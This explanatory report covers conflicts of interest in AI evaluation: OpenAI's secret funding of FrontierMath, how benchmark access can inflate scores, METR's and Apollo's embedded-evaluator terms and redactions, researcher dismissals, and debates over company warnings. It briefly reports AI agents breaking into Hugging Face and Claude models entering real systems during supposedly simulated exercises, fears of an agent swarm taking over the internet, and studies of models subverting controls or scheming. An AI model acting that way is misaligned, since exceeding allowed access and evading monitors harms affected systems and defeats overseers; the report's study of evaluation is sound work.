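| 20 December 2024 | A fifth version of the paper thanks OpenAI for its "support". About seven hours later, OpenAI presents its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. |
| January 2025 | A forum user complains about the secrecy. Epoch apologises and then publishes the terms of ownership and access. |

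The December acknowledgement thanked OpenAI for its "support" but did not say that the company owned the 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch meant to withhold. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

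The mathematicians had even more reason to be surprised. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss problems by email or write them in common online tools, so that the questions would not leak. Epoch had told some of them that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one, and had told others nothing about the funding. Given these precautions, they could naturally assume that no AI company already had the problems.

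Epoch gave two explanations that don't quite match. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the thread that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later wrote that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if the contract only required Epoch to keep OpenAI's name secret, but then the contract doesn't explain why some mathematicians were told nothing about the funding.

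Besiroglu apologized, writing that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work" and that Epoch should have refused any agreement that prevented it from telling them. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to publish the same information about its benchmarks without being asked. Epoch evidently kept the confidence of one donor, Coefficient Giving, after the dispute. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath and about $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, the donor's largest grant to Epoch so far.

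### How access can raise a score without cheating

The obvious fear was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to do so, but only verbally. One commenter offered an even bet that the company would refuse to put the promise in writing. A mathematician who had contributed to the test replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders couldn't check it and researchers often don't notice when test problems get into their training data.

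A company can also gain from a test without training on it. Developers try many versions of a model and keep those that do best. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 versions on 250 problems, and each version can solve 10% of problems of this kind. Each should get about 25 right, but the scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.7 problems. The best of 20 independent scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or about 9 problems. The laboratory can then announce a score of 34 out of 250, or 13.6%, for a model that would score 10% on new problems.

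In this example, nobody has lied or shown the model an answer. The effect is smaller when the versions tend to succeed on the same problems, as versions of one model usually do, and larger when the laboratory makes more comparisons. The laboratory may also use the test to find the model's weaknesses and work on them. The model then really improves, but perhaps mainly in the kinds of mathematics that the test covers. Rival companies without access to the problems can't do the same, so ranking their models against the laboratory's is unfair.

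Some commenters worried less about a false score than about the test helping OpenAI make real progress. They argued that good, hard tests are scarcer than training data, and that a company learns more by running one on hundreds of small experimental models than by receiving a single grade for a finished product. On this view, mathematicians who had hoped to warn people about dangerous AI had helped a company build it faster. Another commenter thought OpenAI would have benefited in much the same way if Epoch had kept the problems and only reported results. That is partly right, but a developer who must send each model to an outside organisation can't use the test every day.

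The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI misused the problems. Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". There is some reason to believe him, because OpenAI received the problems only a few months before it announced o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before completing its own evaluation.

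### What 50 unseen solutions can prove

Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, although it would own these problems too and see the questions. If a model did much worse on them than on the other problems, outsiders would know that something had inflated the main score.

The set's 50 problems are enough to reveal a large exaggeration, but not a small one. A model that can really solve a quarter of such problems should get about 12 right. A model whose true rate is 10% should get about 5, and would get 10 or more only about 2% of the time. But a model whose true rate is 20% would get 10 right on average, which is too close to 12 to distinguish it reliably from a model whose rate is 25%.

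A good result on the held-back problems would also not prove that OpenAI had kept its promise about the rest. If training on the other 250 taught a model methods that work elsewhere, the model would do well on both sets. The comparison tests whether the published score reflects ability on similar problems, which is what most readers want to know, but it can't show how the company produced that ability. It also depends on the two sets being equally difficult and on OpenAI not solving the held-back questions itself, which it could do by paying mathematicians, since it has the questions.

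The set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's first replies described it as if it already existed. Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it, which Epoch's later post confirmed. According to the thread, Besiroglu had said in December that someone other than OpenAI had paid for the set, but Epoch wrote in the later post that OpenAI had commissioned it. These corrections further damaged trust, because Epoch was asking readers to believe its account of a safeguard just after they had learned that it had left out its sponsor.

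### Whose trust suffered

The FrontierMath thread is direct evidence of lost trust among some researchers and other close followers of AI. One commenter didn't object to OpenAI's money or even to its access to the solutions, but was angry about the concealment and predicted that "people won't trust Epoch in the future". Another thought the matter minor until they realised that OpenAI could use a test that other laboratories couldn't. Some readers defended Epoch. One had known its director for about ten years and was confident of his good intentions. Someone replied that good intentions only change how long people take to give in to incentives.

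The reactions resemble those in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, in which control over publication reduced trust more than any payment did. But the forum's users chose to comment, and many care strongly about catastrophic risk from AI, so they are not typical even of researchers. No one had measured their trust in Epoch before the dispute.

The evidence from the Munich case comes mainly from journalists, politicians and other academics. They distrusted Facebook before it made the gift, so their objections can't show how much trust the gift destroyed. Alexander Filipović, a professor of media ethics in Munich, was worried by the arrangement but said he trusted the university. For people like him, TUM's reputation may have kept Facebook's from damaging trust in the institute.

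None of this measures the general public's trust. A German who saw the news in January 2019 may have thought better of Facebook, thought worse of the university, or not changed their opinion of either. Probably few people outside the field had any opinion of Epoch AI before the dispute.

### The comparison with tobacco

After studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette companies set up a research body and promised to pursue the facts. They used it for decades to suggest that the question was still open. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that large technology companies influence universities in similar ways. It describes the companies as a "pseudo-granting body" for AI ethics that can affect what academics study even if nobody intends to manipulate them, because an academic who needs a grant will propose something the company might like.

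Abdalla and Abdalla looked at the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could identify, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Those 77 were 29% of all the faculty, which implies a total of about 265 people, including more than 110 whose funding is unknown. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of the others had company money, to about 73%, if all of them did.

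Among faculty who worked on AI ethics, the share was 58%. That category was broad, since it included anyone with at least one paper on ethics or social impact since 2015. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that technology companies were becoming more interested in AI generally, which could explain why they fund ethicists who work on it. The figures show that company funding was common, but not that companies sought out ethicists to silence them.

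The comparison with tobacco is strongest when it doesn't depend on anyone falsifying results. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues that funding lets companies raise "certain voices and conversations at the expense of others", even if it changes no individual scholar's work. A company could fund only researchers who already think that better software will solve the problem of biased algorithms. All of them could be honest, but the public would hear less from people who think that some uses should be banned. Disclosing the funding on each paper would not correct this, because disclosure covers only the research that was done.

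Its best example of influence comes from an expert group that advised the European Commission on AI, not from a research grant. Four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and industry had the dominant share. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, said that industry representatives removed the proposed "red lines" from the group's guidelines because they wanted a positive vision. Companies had representatives in the group that wrote the guidelines, which is more power than Facebook is known to have had over the Munich institute's papers.

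The tobacco comparison is weaker on motive. Cigarette companies needed scientists to doubt one finding, and internal documents that later came out in court showed the companies' intent. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* says that without such proof, or a way to know what would have happened without the money, it is extremely hard to tell corporate capture from useful collaboration. The comparison fits FrontierMath especially badly. OpenAI wanted a high score, but it also needed a test that others would believe, and Besiroglu pointed out that AI laboratories benefit from tests their models have not seen.

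### Would the work have happened anyway?

Defenders of company funding argue that it pays for useful research that nobody else would support. Researchers who study language technology can hardly avoid relying on companies, even when they take no money from them. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, nearly always one trained by a company. In 2021, Google spent more on DeepMind alone than the U.S. government spent on all non-military AI.

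This supports the defence, but it also shows why independence is difficult. If academics can only study the models that companies release, companies influence the subject whether or not they give grants. Company involvement may also make results harder to check. Among the same 100 papers, 94% of those with only academic authors released their code or data, compared with 75% of those with an industry author.

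It is unclear whether the Munich institute needed Facebook's money. The German government had set aside €500 million for its AI strategy from 2019 and was already paying for another institute that studied similar questions. When the Left party asked whether TUM had applied for federal money instead, the government said it had no information.

Epoch has a better case, because it says it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. One commenter estimated the total cost at $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements and its payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem. Philanthropists could have afforded that, but they may not have wanted to pay for a test of mathematical ability. OpenAI also contributed technical expertise.

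Even if only OpenAI would have paid for the benchmark, its funding did not have to be secret. Besiroglu thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors, and a colleague took this to mean better terms had been possible. Some mathematicians would probably have refused to take part if they had known, so disclosure might have made the benchmark slower or more expensive to produce. Secrecy avoided that problem by denying those mathematicians the information that would have led them to refuse.

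## Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

OpenAI's influence over FrontierMath came from money and a contract. An outside evaluator that takes no company money can still depend on the company, because only the company can supply what the evaluator needs to do its work.

### What only the company can supply

An evaluator who wants to test a model before its release has to get it from the developer. Testing takes many long runs, so the evaluator also wants free tokens, the units in which companies measure and bill language model use. Some of the most important questions are about the company itself, such as how it trained the model or how often its monitors miss bad behaviour, and the evaluator can answer them only with access to the company's staff and internal records.

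For several years, outside testing mostly meant giving evaluators access to a model shortly before launch. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating AI models for deceptive behaviour, were among the laboratories that had tested its o3 model before release.

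Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. This access lets evaluators see more, but it also gives them more to lose if the company withdraws it.

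Even a request from an outsider can help a company find incidents it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during exercises that were meant to be simulated. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

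Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access, since an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The ties of METR and Apollo Research

METR is a non-profit that began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. According to METR, it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could bankrupt it by withdrawing a fee.

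METR accepts "significant free tokens". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic and used the free tokens mostly to analyse data. Tokens create less dependence than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with them and could use donations to buy access to public models, though not to unreleased ones.

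Some of METR's donors have a financial interest in the companies it assesses. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn. In 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round and named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another participant. METR's rule about donations from company employees does not cover investors like these. It is hard to say which way such a tie would push an evaluator, because Tallinn could profit if Anthropic grows but has also signed public calls to pause the development of more powerful AI.

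Investments like these have also caused a dispute at the United Nations. In September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI had ties to donors who had financed AI companies. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules reveal a member's own shares more easily than the investments of a donor who funds the member's institute. But a donor's investments are weaker grounds for suspicion than a salary from an AI company, because the donor may have no say in what the researcher writes.

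People at METR also have personal ties to the companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under similar rules.

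The comparison with accountants is fair, but far fewer people can judge whether a language model is hiding its abilities, and many of them learned the subject at an AI company or alongside people who now work at one. A strict rule against personal ties would exclude much of the available expertise. METR could still keep the staff with the closest ties to a company off assessments of that company.

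Apollo Research and OpenAI have jointly tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and have studied how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents its new role as building on this work. Apollo will therefore examine a company whose safety methods it has already helped to study, which gives it useful knowledge but also a stake in the earlier results. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher on its website. An evaluator that sells software may come to see AI companies as customers, whatever it charges for evaluations.

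Both organisations also need a company's permission to publish what they learn from confidential material. This may be the most important tie, because it directly affects what the public can read.

### The terms of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators as part of a call to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access, and a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

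| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's, with company equipment and a workspace | On site, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Promised as ongoing | A pilot, with four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
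| Company's power over reports | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | METR may say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The main difference is in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. These narrow questions can get thorough answers, but the company helped choose them, and a danger outside all four scopes may get no attention.

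Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, which Huo had reported for NPR. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI could meet this lower standard without keeping Altman's promise.

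Anthropic's terms also vary. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Accenture and Anthropic had announced a business partnership in December 2025 that would train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive without that business, but a harsh assessment of Claude would still be awkward for a firm that sells services built on it.

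Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank examiner's authority comes from the law, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job. Its autumn assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. The work included about fifteen interviews and examined how AI was speeding up research across a whole company.

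Headlines about these agreements made the evaluators sound more independent than they were. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers in the full headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic did lack a veto, but three weeks later METR published a report from which Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Dobler (2026) also called the assessors independent in the headline of *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus*, but promised in the summary to explain who was paid and what the assessors could publish. The first sentence of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's power to require redactions.

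In an experiment by Barrios and colleagues, control over findings reduced trust by 52%. Readers may mind a narrow right like Anthropic's less, especially if reporters explain the difference.

### METR's record of criticism

METR's reviews of Anthropic are one way to test METR's independence. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. METR has reviewed several of these reports, sometimes with access to private versions and other internal evidence.

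In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought were poorly designed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

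Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included Claude's review of its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the same argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They still thought the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

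The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this, but could not share the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. They made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from the company, but did not change their conclusions.

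On 5 November, METR published its assessment of AI's effect on research. The terms were better and gave the company no veto, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The benchmark scores it could discuss gave a best estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Readers can't confirm "about twice" from these figures alone, and the redactions hid most of the stronger evidence.

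Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible reason for hiding research methods, and a safety campaigner might share it, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of information are missing.

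An evaluator who has seen the hidden material can also judge redactions on readers' behalf. METR (2025) reviewed the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found them justified on balance and accurately marked.

The dispute over speed shows how much a private report can add to a public statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August with the private report METR had read. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it found it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was technically consistent with all of this, but readers would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

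The number mattered because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy included a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had publicly questioned a judgement with practical consequences for the company, which is better evidence of independence than criticism of a survey's design.

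METR has also been willing to embarrass OpenAI. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the U.S. Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack. In October, METR described new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents. OpenAI still chose METR as one of its four assessors in November. So an evaluator that criticizes a company does not always lose access, at least while politicians are paying attention.

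### Reading criticism that a company allowed

A company's power to block criticism gives readers no reason to doubt the criticism that is published, but they should consider what may have been left out. If an evaluator writes ten reviews, three of them damning, and the company vetoes two of the damning ones, the public sees eight reviews, of which one is damning. Those eight are misleading as a group, because readers may conclude that serious problems turn up 12.5% of the time instead of 30%.

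An evaluator may also soften a report before the company sees it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had no right to approve the result. But METR wrote that it relies on good relations with companies, and that this affected its choices. It objected to redactions only when they seemed important, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

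Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. The report names four participants, but readers could not have known whether a fifth had started and withdrawn. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR cared about its relations with the companies when it decided which claims were too weak to include. Leaving out weak claims is often good editing, but readers can't check the ones METR dropped. METR stands by its conclusions. Its published criticism is best read as a minimum, since METR had reasons to hold back doubtful complaints and few reasons to exaggerate.

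METR's agreement with the companies deserves more scrutiny than its criticism. In all three of its 2026 reviews described here, it found fault with Anthropic's reasoning or evidence but accepted that the risk was low. An evaluator afraid of losing access might write the same reviews, because a company can tolerate complaints about method more easily than a finding that its model is dangerous. An honest evaluator would also write them if the models weren't very dangerous yet. The second explanation is more likely because METR gave Anthropic little credit for the low risk and attributed it to the models' limited capability, a reason that will stop applying as models improve. A stronger test of METR's independence will come when it believes a company's model is too dangerous to use.

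### Dismissals at OpenAI and Google

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees, who know which records to ask for and which official answers are incomplete. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

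The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't easily decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers told METR, which may include the information that OpenAI considers sensitive. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule to give an evaluator useful information. In January, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy protecting employees' rights to make certain disclosures, including about AI safety. But such a policy protects only some ways of raising a concern, and the dispute is largely about how the researchers communicated.

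Whoever is right, an employee who read about the dismissals might now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. OpenAI's November agreements have a section on assessors' discussions with employees. A clear rule about who may say what could reduce that fear, but it could also make conversations more formal and less informative.

The case also shows how often people move between evaluators and companies. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper about monitoring AI reasoning, lists Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. OpenAI's November terms cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", a usual precaution where people make such moves. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company may be as reluctant to offend it as one who is paid by it.

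Google had an earlier dispute over research by its own staff. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru set conditions for complying and offered to discuss a departure date if Google refused them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had not allowed enough time for internal review.

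*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared in 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, so Google did not manage to keep it from the public. Google's control over publication may have had a larger effect on papers that nobody heard about. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics", and had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. An outside evaluator can at least negotiate the right to say that a company cut its report, a right that employees usually lack.

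### Changing who pays and who decides

Some reformers want AI companies to pay into a common fund, from which a neutral body would hire evaluators. No company could then punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. A levy of 0.1% on combined revenue of $100 billion, for example, would raise $100 million a year, more than METR raised in a recent six-month period.

The best evidence that evaluators report too favorably on companies they depend on comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment on this system. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, as usual, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did.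 For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the common fund. A smoke measurement is also far easier to check than a judgment about whether a model has hidden goals. But the experiment does show that a legal duty to be audited is not enough to ensure honest reports, because the false reports came from audits the law required. If a government required AI companies to hire evaluators but let the companies choose and pay them, it could create a market for lenient evaluators.

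Under public funding, companies would no longer pay their evaluators or be able to choose lenient ones, but governments have interests too. A government that wants its national AI industry to succeed may not welcome an alarming report. METR already receives some money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. Government testing has its own problems, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* calls it broken in the title. A public institute that relies on voluntary agreements needs the companies' cooperation as much as METR does.

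METR's main problem is access, which neither public money nor a levy would solve. Only a law or an enforceable contract can give an evaluator the right to see a model that the company would prefer to hide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which draws on auditing in other industries, proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. A mandatory audit could address all three problems, but only if somebody other than the company chose the auditor and had the power to act on a bad result.

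Disclosing ties is cheaper and could start immediately. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. A useful disclosure would state the fees, who chose the questions, what access the company refused, what it removed from the report and whether it could end the arrangement. METR and Apollo have published some of this voluntarily. A legal requirement would also cover evaluators with worse terms, who have less reason to disclose them.

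## Company warnings and the charge of self-interest, from GPT-2 to 2026

An outside evaluator can check whether a company is playing down a danger. Critics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products because alarm is good for business. This suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to release the full version.

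### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue for several paragraphs in fairly coherent prose. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It was concerned that people might use the model to write fake news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It did not suggest that GPT-2 could escape human control. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

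The headlines were less tentative. Wired called GPT-2 *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*, and The Guardian ran *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators*. Some researchers objected within days. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hyping work that it prevented other scientists from reproducing. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*.

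The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in February had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

This doesn't settle whether the warning was justified, because the delay might have prevented the misuse. But in August two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. No wave of fake articles followed, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

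The publicity came at a useful time for OpenAI, which had been a non-profit but set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. Nothing public shows that OpenAI held the model back to attract investors, but the timing helps explain why people still bring up GPT-2 when an AI company issues a warning. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

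### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon evidently expected to be accused of hype, because he added that his fears were not a "marketing stunt".

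Fortune's full headline referred to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but according to the article, the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson wrote in his Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that Coxon had spent no more than four months at Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

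On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly doing the work of building its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

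He proposed three steps. Every leading company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

That same day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, publicly agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. Olson (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that four companies had endorsed "a potential pause", stronger wording than Amodei had used. Stock markets around the world dipped on the Monday.

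Olson said a pause was unlikely because nobody trusted AI companies. Anthropic was about to file for what many expected to be the largest share sale in history, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Olson compared the situation to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, meeting stock analysts.

The companies and the White House then took voluntary measures. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Congress imposed no new duties on the companies because Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

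### What the critics objected to

The most prominent critic was David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired the President's science council. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks had no objection to a slowdown but opposed what the companies wanted from the government. He told them that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He also told them to stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes. He questioned METR's independence as well, because of its ties to Anthropic.

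Sacks also doubted the alarm itself, saying in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." He suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Olson reports a more generous view from Gavin Baker, a technology investor, who thought Amodei was surely sincere but that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker objected to concentrated power: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine and agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the head of the company in the lead should set the pace for everyone.

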